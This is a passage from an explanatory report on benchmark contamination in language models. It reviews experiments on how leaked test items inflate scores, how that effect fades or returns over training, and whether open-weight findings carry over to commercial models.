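In those experiments, the training set consisted entirely of duplicates, whereas only 500 of the 10,000 training examples in the previous section's experiment were semantic duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues based this proportion on MBPP. About 40% of the sampled texts in the top 0.1% by similarity were true duplicates, which gives 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or 4 in every 10,000 examples for each task.

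These are the scores of the clean and contaminated copies after five and ten passes through the training set:

| Model | Passes | Seen: clean | Seen: contaminated | Gap | Unseen: clean | Unseen: contaminated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 5 | 56.3% | 58.1% | 1.8 | 57.4% | 56.5% | −0.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 10 | 52.5% | 69.4% | 16.9 | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 59.5% | 59.4% | −0.1 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 5.2 |
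| Qwen3 8B | 10 | 60.4% | 73.6% | 13.2 | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5 | 55.4% | 70.4% | 15.0 | 56.4% | 69.0% | 12.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10 | 62.3% | 77.6% | 15.3 | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 |

After ten passes, the contaminated copy of Olmo 3 leads the other copy by 16.9 points on the seen mysteries and 11.4 points on the unseen ones. The lead on the seen mysteries can include both what it learned about those particular mysteries and what it learned about solving murder mysteries in general. Only the general learning can help on the unseen mysteries, because neither copy trained on duplicates of them. If that learning was equally useful on both halves, about 5.5 points of the lead on the seen mysteries came from familiarity with the mysteries themselves.

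However, the contaminated copy did not improve by 11.4 points on the unseen items. After five passes, it was 0.9 points behind the clean copy. Over the next five, it gained 5.9 points while the clean copy lost 6.4:

**−0.9 + 5.9 + 6.4 = 11.4**

More than half of the final gap therefore corresponds to the clean copy getting worse. Repeating the same 10,000 examples so many times may have made the clean copy worse at tasks they did not include, while the duplicates maintained the other copy's performance on mysteries. In that case, part of the duplicates' effect was to prevent a decline. If we compare the contaminated copy's final score with the clean copy's score after five passes, the lead on unseen items shrinks to 5.0 points, while the lead on seen items is still 13.1. This isn't a fair comparison, since one copy has had twice as much training, but it shows that the result on unseen items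 depends much more on the decline. That result is also only just statistically significant (p = 0.037).

The clean copies of both Qwen models kept improving between the fifth and tenth passes, but the contaminated copies still finished 9.9 and 11.4 points ahead on unseen items. So the best evidence that semantic duplicates help with unseen mysteries comes from the Qwen models, the two whose training data is private.

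Exact duplicates raised the Qwen models' scores on seen items far more than semantic duplicates did. After ten passes, Qwen3 got 99.2% of the seen mysteries right with exact duplicates and 73.6% with semantic ones. On unseen mysteries, it got 65.6% right with exact duplicates and 68.9% with semantic ones, a difference that could be chance. A developer who removed only exact duplicates from such a training set would therefore prevent most of the memorization but perhaps none of the broader gain.

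### Is the dose really natural?

The rate of 4 in 10,000 comes from beginners' programming tasks, which are far more common in training data than MuSR's murder mysteries. The experiment therefore shows what might happen if each mystery were duplicated as often as an easy programming exercise.

Extrapolating from one item to a whole benchmark is a bigger problem. With 125 seen mysteries, duplicates made up 5% of the training set. For the 257 tasks in MBPP's test set, the same number of duplicates per item would make up about 10%. But the true share for MBPP could be much lower, because one training example can duplicate several tasks. For example, a program that finds the elements two lists share also solves the task of checking whether they share any. In the MuSR experiment, each duplicate belonged to only one mystery.

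Matching the rate of duplicates per item is reasonable for the seen items. The unseen items had no duplicates, so the total number in the training set matters more for them. One in twenty training examples was a murder mystery, which gives a model a lot of practice at solving them. If only ten of the mysteries had leaked at the same rate, there would have been 40 duplicates instead of 500, and the gain on unseen items might have been much smaller. Spiesberger and colleagues did not vary the number of leaked mysteries, so we can't tell how quickly the gain would shrink.

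They argue that their rate may be too low for other models. Their judge missed some duplicates, and developers now often produce reworded training data on purpose. Such rewording is a good reason to expect more duplicates of common material, but it is less clear that this applies to unusual puzzles like those in MuSR.

### Gaperon: a large dose with a modest effect

A training set with 5% reworded mysteries can add more than ten points, but *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) found that a much larger amount of actual test questions did not produce near-perfect scores. The team, based mainly at the French research institute Inria, built a family of open French-English models and deliberately contaminated some of them late in training, naming the contaminated versions Garlic.

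For the version with 8 billion parameters, this last stage covered 100 billion tokens, a mixture of benchmark test sets and other training data in varying proportions. Test data had to make up 16% of the mixture before the model matched the average score of Qwen2 7B, an ordinary model of similar size. Larger shares brought diminishing gains, even with hundreds of passes through the test data. Above 75%, the model memorized the data so literally that small changes in prompt format could make its scores collapse.

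The released models can be compared with versions called Pepper, which had about the same total amount of training and came from the same runs, but without the test sets:

| Model size | Benchmark | Pepper | Garlic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Average of the English and French tests | 58.2% | 58.6% |
| 8 billion | MMLU | 52.0% | 64.9% |
| 24 billion | MMLU | 52.2% | 79.8% |

The two larger models started from nearly the same MMLU score, but the 24-billion-parameter one gained about twice as much as the other. Bigger models may be better at absorbing test data while also learning from other text. However, the two models had different training histories, so size may not be the only reason.

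Zhou and colleagues brought Llama 2 7B to 96% on MMLU by training it only on benchmark material. Godey and colleagues mixed in other text, which they suggest stopped their model from fitting the test data completely. They also shuffled the answer options, so memorizing that the answer to a question is "B" would not help.

Some of the gains extended to tests that were not in the mixture. On CareQA, a test of medical knowledge, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 56.3% with 16% test data, compared with 39.4% for Pepper. Changes on three other held-out tests were small. Giving the model a new test would not easily have exposed this contamination, because its score fell by no more than a point on any of the four. However, when the model continued short stories, a judge model rated the results lower for coherence, style and originality, while ratings for grammar stayed about the same.

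The team also looked for an effect of accidental contamination, without training any models themselves. They found 24% of MMLU's questions word for word in the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same series as Olmo 3. OLMo 2 7B scored 6.2 points higher on those questions than on the rest. But EuroLLM 9B, which a different team trained on different data, also scored 6.4 points higher on them. EuroLLM's training data may contain the questions too, or the questions may just be easier.

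### Does rewriting a benchmark undo contamination?

Deliberately contaminated models are also useful for testing remedies. One popular remedy is to reword a leaked benchmark so that memorized answers no longer help. Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of doing this on their ten contaminated models.

Their checks on the contamination show how widely the effect of the same recipe can vary. These are the smallest and largest increases in accuracy among the ten models:

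| Benchmark | Mild recipe | Intensive recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.9 to 9.6 points | 2.2 to 40.4 points |
| MMLU | 2.3 to 15.6 points | 4.2 to 18.8 points |
| TruthfulQA | 4.2 to 30.2 points | 13.1 to 53.5 points |
| GSM8K | 0.8 to 37.1 points | 3.3 to 54.7 points |
| RepliQA | 0.8 to 83.1 points | 1.9 to 92.9 points |

When fine-tuned on test questions from RepliQA, which are about fictional people and places, Falcon3 10B gained almost nothing, while Yi-1.5 34B learned nearly the whole test, so a single estimate of the effect of contamination would not describe both models.

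Each question appeared three times under both recipes, because the mild mixture contained three copies of the benchmark. The main difference was that the mild mixture also contained 20,000 general examples. The intensive recipe raised scores more for all ten models on all five benchmarks. Other text in the training data therefore seems to weaken the effect of a leak even when the number of copies stays the same, which fits the explanation Godey and colleagues give for their own modest gains.

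To judge a rewriting method, Sun and colleagues compare results question by question. They define two measures:

**fidelity = share of questions on which the uncontaminated model gets the same result (right or wrong) before and after rewriting**

**resistance = share of rewritten questions on which the uncontaminated and contaminated models get the same result**

Suppose rewriting a 100-question benchmark changes the uncontaminated model's result on 10 questions. Fidelity is then 0.90. If the contaminated model's result differs from the uncontaminated model's on 15 of the rewritten questions, resistance is 0.85. A good method needs high values for both, because replacing a mathematics test with a history test would give high resistance, but the new test would not measure mathematics.

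None of the methods scored well on both resistance and fidelity across the benchmarks. The original MMLU questions had a resistance of 0.882 under the mild recipe. Replacing words with synonyms raised this only to 0.888, with a fidelity of 0.935. MPA, which changes the questions much more by adding context, rewording them and changing the options, raised resistance to 0.901, but fidelity fell to 0.686. Having a model write new questions based on the old ones gave resistance as high as 0.971, with a fidelity of 0.655.

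Low fidelity can mean that the rewriting has changed the question's meaning. In one case, MPA turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the minimum voting age in the United States, so the benchmark's answer was no longer correct. Someone would have to check the rewritten questions by hand, which removes much of the advantage over writing a new test.

Fidelity and resistance can also overstate how well a method works. Translating RepliQA into Chinese gave a fidelity of 0.962 and a resistance of 0.966. But RepliQA's facts are invented, so models can answer almost none of its questions before contamination. A model that fails nearly every question in both versions will have high fidelity, and if it cannot use what it memorized in English to answer in Chinese, resistance will be high too. The result shows that translation blocked these memorized answers, but not that the translated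 test measures ability as well as the original.

### Practicing the task without the questions

A model can gain an advantage on a benchmark without seeing any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this with 56 open-weight base models. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to describe adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. They then fitted this formula to the models' scores:

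**accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r**

C is the compute used in pretraining, and c is the level below which a model can only guess. The score from guessing is r, and α is how quickly accuracy rises with compute. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same compute. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

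The researchers suspected that newer models had simply had more practice at these kinds of tasks. To test this, they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks.

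The researchers also reproduced the newer models' lead using only older models. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the practice material and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' actual lead. After the researchers gave both groups the same additional fine-tuning, the difference was 0.6 points on each benchmark.

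Memorized test questions are unlikely to explain the newer models' lead on MMLU, because the lead depended on the question format. MMLU normally lists four options and asks for a letter. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question, the lead fell to 0.8 points, which could be chance. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use the second format, newer models had no clear lead until the researchers converted the questions to MMLU's format, which produced a lead of 11 to 12 points. A model that had memorized the answers should have had some advantage in either format.

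The study cannot prove what the newer models' developers did, since most had not published their training data. Equal scores after fine-tuning also don't mean that their original lead was fake, because a model can be better at answering multiple-choice questions, which is a real skill, without knowing more about law or chemistry.

The same issue complicates the gains on unseen mysteries in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment. Their 500 semantic duplicates followed MuSR's own recipe, so they also gave the model practice at the task. The comparison they used to rule out mere similarity doesn't show whether practice caused the gains, because the training texts most similar to MuSR included no puzzles of that kind. A better comparison would be a third training set of 500 new mysteries made by the same recipe but unrelated to any in the benchmark. If that set raised the score on unseen items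 just as much, the gain would come from practice, whether or not the benchmark had leaked.

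## Does fine-tuning at the end of training imitate exposure during pretraining?

Fine-tuning imitates a leak near the end of training reasonably well. But as Singh and colleagues pointed out, it poorly imitates exposure to a few test questions scattered through pretraining.

In a fine-tuning experiment, test items often make up much of a small training set. The model may train on them several times, and researchers test it as soon as training stops. In pretraining, a leaked question may be one short passage among trillions of tokens, and the model then trains on other text for weeks or months before post-training. To find out how much these differences matter, several groups have put test items into the pretraining data.

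### Reciting the MATH test set

Schaeffer and colleagues replaced some of the ordinary web text in their small models' pretraining data with copies of the MATH test set, including its worked solutions, so the total amount of training stayed the same. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. In the test, the models wrote out solutions, and a program checked the final answers.

As described earlier, scores hardly moved with up to 10 copies of the test set and jumped at around 100, but the models had learned something from it well before the jump. The researchers also measured loss, the average negative log-probability of each token in the reference solutions. A lower loss means the text is more familiar or easier to predict. They used the uncontaminated models to estimate the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power. With a single copy of the test set, almost all the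 models had a loss below that floor. The floor is extrapolated from five small models, so its exact value is doubtful, but one copy lowered the loss even though it hardly changed the scores.

The researchers then altered the problems, changing only the wording in one version and only the numbers in another. Models trained with 0 to 316 copies of the original test set solved at most 0.04% of the altered problems. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the gains were memorization. That is convincing for these models, but the uncontaminated ones could solve almost no MATH problems. They had little mathematical skill for the leaked problems to improve, so the experiment can't show whether a more capable model would have learned something general.

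The models' memorization was also fragile at high sampling temperatures. Scores were stable up to a temperature of 0.56, but at a temperature of 1, the score of models trained with 1,000 copies fell by a factor of 40, to about the level of uncontaminated models. At temperature 0, a model always writes its most probable next token, so it can recite a solution as long as each correct token is even slightly more probable than the alternatives. At temperature 1, it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the chance of an error grows with the length of the solution. If it gives every correct token a probability of 99%, it will recite a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time.

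Raising the temperature reduced accuracy more on longer solutions. For the largest model with 316 copies, raising it from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by about 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. Longer solutions were generally harder to recite, but only the direction of this effect is clear, because the paper gives two incompatible accounts of how scores decline. Its main text describes an exponential fall at low contamination and a slower one at high contamination, while a figure caption attributes the exponential fall to heavily contaminated models at higher temperatures.

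Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum", which is too strong as general advice because a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter. A model that has memorized that letter has few chances to go wrong, even at high temperature.

### How later training wears a leak away

In the same study, the researchers trained some models for up to 16 times as long, on fresh text. The extra training lowered test-set loss for models with little contamination but raised it for those with a lot. The effect reversed at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and at one copy for the 93-million-parameter model.

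Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, looked more closely at how this happens. They trained models on web text mixed with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Different questions appeared different numbers of times, and 10,000 did not appear at all. The models wrote nothing. A program simply checked which answer each model considered most probable. These are the results with about 20 training tokens per parameter:

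| Parameters | Questions not in the data | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies raised accuracy by 6 to 16 points here, while ten copies barely raised the MATH scores. The answer format is a likely reason. A model needs only a slight preference for the right option to choose it, but it has to get a long series of tokens right to recite a solution.

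Larger models also gained more from the same number of copies. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) found the same in machine translation. They inserted test sentences with their translations into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Scores on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, rose by up to 30 points, and the inflation was 2.5 times as large for the bigger model.

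More training data, by contrast, shrank the advantage from contamination. The "Chinchilla" scaling laws, named after a 2022 model, recommend roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, but developers now usually train on much more. Bordt and colleagues found that 12 copies gave their smallest model an 18-point advantage at twice the Chinchilla amount and no measurable advantage at 15 times that amount.

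To see whether the model was forgetting, the researchers put all the copies of the leaked questions into one early stretch of training, between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens. After another 2.5 billion tokens of clean text, the model still did better on the leaked questions. After another 12.5 billion, the advantage was gone, even for questions with 144 copies. However, some of the advantage remained when the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text.

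They also tested this on a larger model, OLMo 7B, by inserting four copies of four benchmarks partway through its pretraining. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared after they ran 13% of the remaining pretraining. A fine-tuning study that tested the model straight after exposure would have reported the full 17-point gain.

One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a constant learning rate γ and weight decay λ, the share of an earlier update that directly remains after n steps is:

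**share left = (1 − γ × λ)ⁿ**

If γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% of an early update is left after 100,000 steps. Forgetting was faster than this in the experiments. Bordt and colleagues therefore estimate that OLMo 7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end of training, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These estimates are rough because an early update can still influence the model indirectly, by changing what it learns next.

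Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a larger controlled experiment in *Hubble*. They trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Both models in a pair trained on essentially the same text, but the researchers inserted book passages, biographies, test items and other material into one model's training data. These insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller dataset. The researchers randomly chose how many times to insert each test item, from 0 to 256. The model trained without the insertions shows how the contaminated one would have done on the same items without the leak.

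The comparison is not perfect. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) use the pairs to study how to correct inflated scores, and they note that the two models sometimes disagree even on items that neither has seen.

With 100 billion training tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks: PopQA (factual questions), HellaSwag and PIQA (everyday physical tasks). With 500 billion tokens, the same number of copies generally had a weaker effect. The team also trained 1-billion-parameter models with all the inserted text in one part of training. By the end of training, the models had not retained text inserted only in the first quarter, but they memorized more when the text was inserted only in the last quarter than when the copies were spread throughout.

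Bordt and colleagues, by contrast, found the strongest effect for questions whose copies were spread evenly through training. They placed the copies at random and compared the questions afterwards, so few questions would have had every copy near the end of training. The *Hubble* experiment put all the copies near the end, which is closer to what fine-tuning does.

### A leak can come back

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found evidence that early leaks may not be harmless. They continued the pretraining of four open-weight models (Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B, and Gemma 3 1B and 4B) on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. They trained two versions of each model, one with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets placed in the first 2 billion tokens, and one without the test sets.

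The contaminated versions' scores rose sharply and then fell back. After the remaining 23 billion tokens, those versions had almost no consistent lead. The researchers then post-trained both versions on the benchmarks' official training questions, with no test items. After that, the contaminated version led by more than 2 points in almost every comparison, and by about 4 at most. Some information from the leak had apparently survived without affecting the scores before post-training, much as a single copy of MATH had lowered the loss without raising the score.

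The gaps that return are small, though. The paper calculates 95% intervals from the number of test questions, and these leave out variation between training runs. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so at an accuracy of 60% the interval around the difference between two models would be about ±3.7 points. Many of the individual gaps could therefore be chance. The better evidence is that nearly all of them are in the same direction.

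The starting models may not have been clean either. A larger Qwen2.5 model could recite much of MATH-500, as described earlier, and the smaller ones may have seen GSM8K. If so, post-training could also have restored recall of some memorized test material in the supposedly clean versions, which would make the measured gap too small.

The researchers compared two kinds of post-training, supervised fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning method GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning usually produced the larger gap on the contaminated benchmarks, except with the smallest Qwen model. But it did not increase the contaminated models' lead on two related tests, GSMPlus and HumanEval. GRPO did. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this to mean that supervised fine-tuning brings back specific answers, while reinforcement learning turns some of the leaked material into more general skill. For mathematics, they compare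 the two leads:

**d = lead on GSM8K − lead on GSMPlus**

The measure d is the contaminated version's lead on GSM8K minus its lead on GSMPlus, so if it is 4 points ahead on GSM8K and 1 point ahead on GSMPlus, d is 3. After supervised fine-tuning, d was higher in larger models. After GRPO it was lower, and sometimes negative.

This is weak evidence of a general gain, because GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions. A model that remembers how to solve an original question may also solve the edited version, so a lower d could also mean the leak affected both tests. HumanEval is a separate benchmark and a better check, but the researchers reported coding results only for the larger models because the smaller ones' scores were too noisy. They also acknowledge that the leaked questions used the same prompt as the evaluation, which may have helped the models with that format.

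The GRPO result is consistent with Tan and colleagues' finding that GRPO stored none of the secrets in its own training data, because here the model had learned the answers earlier and reinforcement learning only had to make them easier to produce.

Kocyigit and Yildirim's result conflicts more sharply with that of Schaeffer and colleagues, who also fine-tuned contaminated models on clean practice questions. This lowered the loss on the test set when pretraining had included fewer than 10 copies of MATH, but raised it when there had been more than 10. They think the models were learning some mathematics but forgetting the solutions they had memorized. Both results can be right, because a model can forget some of the answers and still do better than one that never saw them. Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model with itself before fine-tuning, while Kocyigit and Yildirim compared each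 contaminated model with a clean version after the same fine-tuning.

### Memorized answers or a general gain?

The pretraining studies mostly found that exposure helped only with the leaked questions. Bordt and colleagues contaminated one model so heavily that it scored over 97% on the leaked questions. It scored 42.2% on unseen questions, compared with 41.9% for a clean model. In *Hubble*, contamination did not improve scores on unseen items, apart from small gains on PopQA and some versions of HellaSwag.

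One benchmark, WinoGrande, has pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. After training on one sentence of a pair, the *Hubble* models did worse on the other than on sentences from pairs they had never seen, because they had learned the answer without learning what it depended on.

By contrast, Spiesberger and colleagues found a lead of 10 to 11 points on unseen murder mysteries after fine-tuning at what they considered a realistic dose. The studies differ in many ways at once:

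| Study | Largest model | When exposure happened | Dose | What the model had to do | Gain beyond the leaked items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 344 million | Throughout pretraining | Up to 316 copies | Write a solution | None on altered problems |
| Bordt and colleagues | 1.6 billion from scratch | During pretraining | Up to 144 copies | Choose an option | None on unseen questions |
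| Wei and colleagues | 8 billion | During pretraining | Up to 256 copies | Mostly choose an option | Little or none |
| Kocyigit and Yildirim | 4 billion | Early in continued pretraining | 5 copies | Write a solution | Some on related tests, after reinforcement learning only |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | 9 billion | Fine-tuning at the end | 5% of examples, ten passes | Reason, then answer | 10 to 11 points on unseen items |

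The models' starting ability probably explains part of the disagreement. Even the 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* model scored only 28% on MMLU after 100 billion tokens, when guessing gives 25%. *Hubble* reports that models with this amount of training could not answer MMLU questions after training on paraphrases of them. Llama 2 13B started from a much higher score, and it gained 31 points on MMLU when Yang and colleagues trained it only on rephrased questions. But the *Hubble* models could learn from some paraphrases, since they answered new questions about fictional people after training on reworded biographies. Facts about a person may be easier to learn from paraphrases than the answers to exam questions.

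Dose also affects how much practice the model gets. The murder mysteries made up a large enough share of the fine-tuning data to give the model practice, but the same number scattered through 100 billion tokens would give it almost none. Wei and colleagues similarly suggest that a model can memorize a handful of test examples seen in pretraining but can't learn the task from them.

The mysteries also came with a stronger model's reasoning, and a model learns much less about how to solve the next question from a multiple-choice question with its correct option. But worked solutions are not enough by themselves, since MATH has them and the small models still learned nothing general.

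The studies also define duplicates and unseen items differently, and a model could pass one study's test while failing the other's. A reworded MATH problem tests whether the model can recognize an item it has seen, while a new mystery tests whether training on some items helps with others.

Calling a question "unseen" can be misleading when a benchmark's items resemble each other. Bordt and colleagues filtered out near-duplicates before dividing up the questions, using a deliberately strict filter that removed 7,386 of PIQA's 16,113. This makes gains less likely to spread to the held-out questions. *Hubble* found that gains did spread on ELLie, a language test in which many examples share their first sentence. Standard models scored near zero, but contaminated models got more than half right even among examples the team had never inserted, because the training data included closely related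 ones. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether this is contamination or generalization.

None of these studies varied the model's ability, the dose and the stage of training separately while measuring gains on unseen items, so it is unclear which of the three matters most. The disagreement is therefore not good evidence that either the pretraining results or the fine-tuning results are wrong.

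### Which real leaks does fine-tuning resemble?

Fine-tuning imitates a leak well when the test questions got into a developer's supervised fine-tuning data, because in both cases the model sees questions and answers in a relatively small dataset and gets little training afterwards. An experiment that mixes test items with ordinary post-training examples, as Spiesberger and colleagues' did, imitates this kind of leak more closely than one that trains on the test alone.

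Fine-tuning at the end of training is also a fair guide to leaks late in pretraining, such as the GPQA questions in Soofi S's data, although those questions were a much smaller part of the mixture. It is a less suitable guide to leaks into reinforcement learning data, such as the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's, because reinforcement learning makes a model memorize answers less efficiently.

Leaks in recent models seem to involve both main stages of training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) describes an experiment that let four public base models keep writing after they had answered a benchmark question. It reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then produced other questions from the same test, along with their reference answers. Across the full experiment, the model reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K, compared with 9.1% and 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

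ERNIE evidently still had these tests memorized at the end of pretraining. It reproduced some of them in their published order, which suggests that the data contained whole test files rather than a few scattered questions. Its output doesn't show how many copies the data contained or when they appeared during training. If they appeared late or in large numbers, fine-tuning on exact duplicates could imitate this leak better than the experiments in which the effect of small, early exposure faded.

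The same researchers found signs of a leak in the post-training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an agent model. While working on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer skills, it stated what may have been hidden grading rules on nine, compared with one for its predecessor. An automatic judge identified these cases, and a model could guess some of the rules without a leak. In a music task, for example, Kimi gave the required ranges for four choir voices, which are fairly standard in music teaching. Still, the difference between the two versions is consistent with a leak late in training, which fine-tuning can imitate.

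Testing a model straight after fine-tuning it on benchmark items will probably exaggerate how much of the gain would last if the model had instead seen a few copies early in a long pretraining run. This applies to *LeakScale* and to Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, since neither followed the exposure with clean training. A closer imitation would expose one of two identical models to the test items, continue training both on fresh text, and then give both the same clean post-training. Researchers would need to test both models after every stage, because if they stopped before post-training, as most of the pretraining studies did, they could miss an effect of the leak that reappears later.

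## Do results from open-weight models hold for commercial ones?

Experiments on open-weight models make it very likely that training on test questions can raise a commercial model's score, but the size of the gain in those experiments is a poor estimate of the gain in a commercial model.

A result can hold for commercial models in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to separate four claims:

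| Claim | Example | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Training on test questions can change a model's score on them | Very probably |
| Mechanism | The model remembers particular answers, or learns how to solve that kind of question | Both can probably happen, but in unknown proportions |
| Direction | Exposure raises the score | Usually, and most reliably for exact duplicates with answers |
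| Size | Exposure adds 10 points | No |

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) advises researchers to use open-weight models where they can, and readers to be skeptical of results from closed models unless the study has to be about one. This is good advice for learning how contamination works in general, but results from an open-weight model can only partly show how inflated a particular closed model's score is.

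### Is there an effect at all?

As far as their developers have disclosed, commercial models work in broadly the same way as open ones and are also trained largely on web text. Any developer's crawler can collect the same public benchmarks, and keeping the weights private doesn't change what a model has learned.

Training on test data has also inflated scores in models from several companies. *DyePack* (2025) describes a way to plant hidden patterns in a benchmark to expose models trained on it. It includes experiments on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models, and reports that a single pass through the test data can be enough to inflate scores.

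Training on the benchmarks' official training questions does not alone explain these results. Xiao and Cheng fine-tuned some Llama 2 models on test questions and others only on the official training questions. They then measured how much better each model did on the original test questions than on reworded ones, and subtracted the same gap for the clean base model. The remaining gap was 18.7 points on average for models trained on the test questions and −1.2 points, indistinguishable from zero, for those trained only on the official training questions.

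There is direct evidence of exposure in commercial models too. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that models from three companies could reproduce parts of the benchmark. Anthropic first wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. It later corrected the card to state that it had trained on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test puzzles. It also replaced the public test scores with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used for training.

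This is a commercial counterpart to testing a model on unseen items. Memorized answers to the public puzzles can't raise the semi-private score, but whatever else the model learned from training on them can. The correction gives no score for a version trained without those puzzles, so it doesn't show how much that training helped.

Together, this evidence makes it hard to argue that commercial models are unaffected by contamination. But scores on some leaked benchmarks may not be inflated, since exposure sometimes has no measurable effect on open models.

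### How the effect works, and in which direction

Contamination can affect even open models of similar size differently. In the murder-mystery experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues trained some copies of each model on exact duplicates of half the mysteries. After ten passes, Olmo 3 scored 51.2% on the other half, compared with 51.0% for its clean copy. Qwen3.5 scored 75.0%, compared with 63.3% for its clean copy. So training on leaked mysteries helped Qwen3.5 with new ones but apparently didn't help Olmo 3.

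The models also differed on TrueDetective, the control benchmark. Qwen3 improved modestly on it after training on semantic duplicates, but Olmo 3 did not. A commercial model could behave like any of the three models. It might gain little from practice because it already knows how to solve such puzzles, in which case most of its gain would come from remembering answers. Or it might be better than a small model at generalizing from a few examples.

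A model also needs some ability before it can benefit from contamination. In machine-translation experiments, Kocyigit and colleagues found that leaked translations had a measurable effect only if the model had seen enough text in the language. When it had, the effect was larger for language pairs that the model had originally translated less well.

The direction of the effect is more consistent, since exposure usually raises scores. The exceptions described earlier involved small models and unusual training material, such as heavily altered logic puzzles. Commercial developers also test their models during training and would probably investigate if a batch of data lowered a benchmark score. They have less reason to investigate a rise, so leaks that raise scores are more likely to go uncorrected before release.

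### Why the size does not carry over

To predict how many points a leak would change a model's benchmark score, we would need to know the model's size, the rest of its training data, the data filters, the amount of leaked data it was trained on, the stage of training at which the leak happened, and the training that followed. Developers of commercial models publish little of this, and some of the missing facts would raise the estimate while others would lower it.

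Larger models seem to learn more from each copy. Schaeffer and colleagues found this at every dose, and Kocyigit and colleagues found it even with a single copy. If this holds at commercial scale, experiments on small models underestimate the effect of a leak. But commercial models probably train on far more data. Spiesberger and colleagues note that some runs for Meta's Llama 4 used 30 trillion tokens. The effect of a few early copies tends to fade as training continues.

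The number of duplicates in commercial training data is also uncertain. It may be higher than in Olmo 3's data because of the deliberate rewording described earlier, and the search by Spiesberger and colleagues did not cover the most advanced synthetic data used for reinforcement learning. But a company with a large budget could filter out reworded test questions with a language model, which would work much better than searching for matching text. Outsiders don't know which companies do this, or how well.

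Even when the model, the dose and the training are the same, the effect of contamination can vary greatly between benchmarks, so the result on one may be a poor guide to the result on another. In an experiment from *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 clean reasoning examples and three copies of six benchmarks, 13,735 examples in all. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 clean examples. The score on AIME 2025 rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, while the score on another mathematics competition, AMC 2023, stayed at 77.5%.

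### How starting ability changes the gain

A leak can add many points to a weak model's score and few to a strong one's, simply because the strong model has fewer wrong answers to correct. The formula from the first section shows how large the difference can be:

**inflation = r × (p_seen − p_unseen)**

Suppose 30% of a benchmark's items leak to two models, so r = 0.3:

| | Strong model | Weak model |
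|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the seen items without exposure | 95% | 10% |
| Accuracy on the same items with exposure | 99% | 80% |
| Inflation of the whole benchmark score | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points | 0.3 × 70 = 21 points |
| Share of errors on seen items that exposure removed | 4/5 = 80% | 70/90 = 78% |

The inflation is more than 17 times as large for the weak model, although the leak removed almost the same share of errors in both. If we call this share g, we can rewrite the formula as:

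**inflation = r × g × (1 − p_unseen)**

Since g can't be more than 1, this leak could add at most 1.5 points to the strong model's score and 27 to the weak model's.

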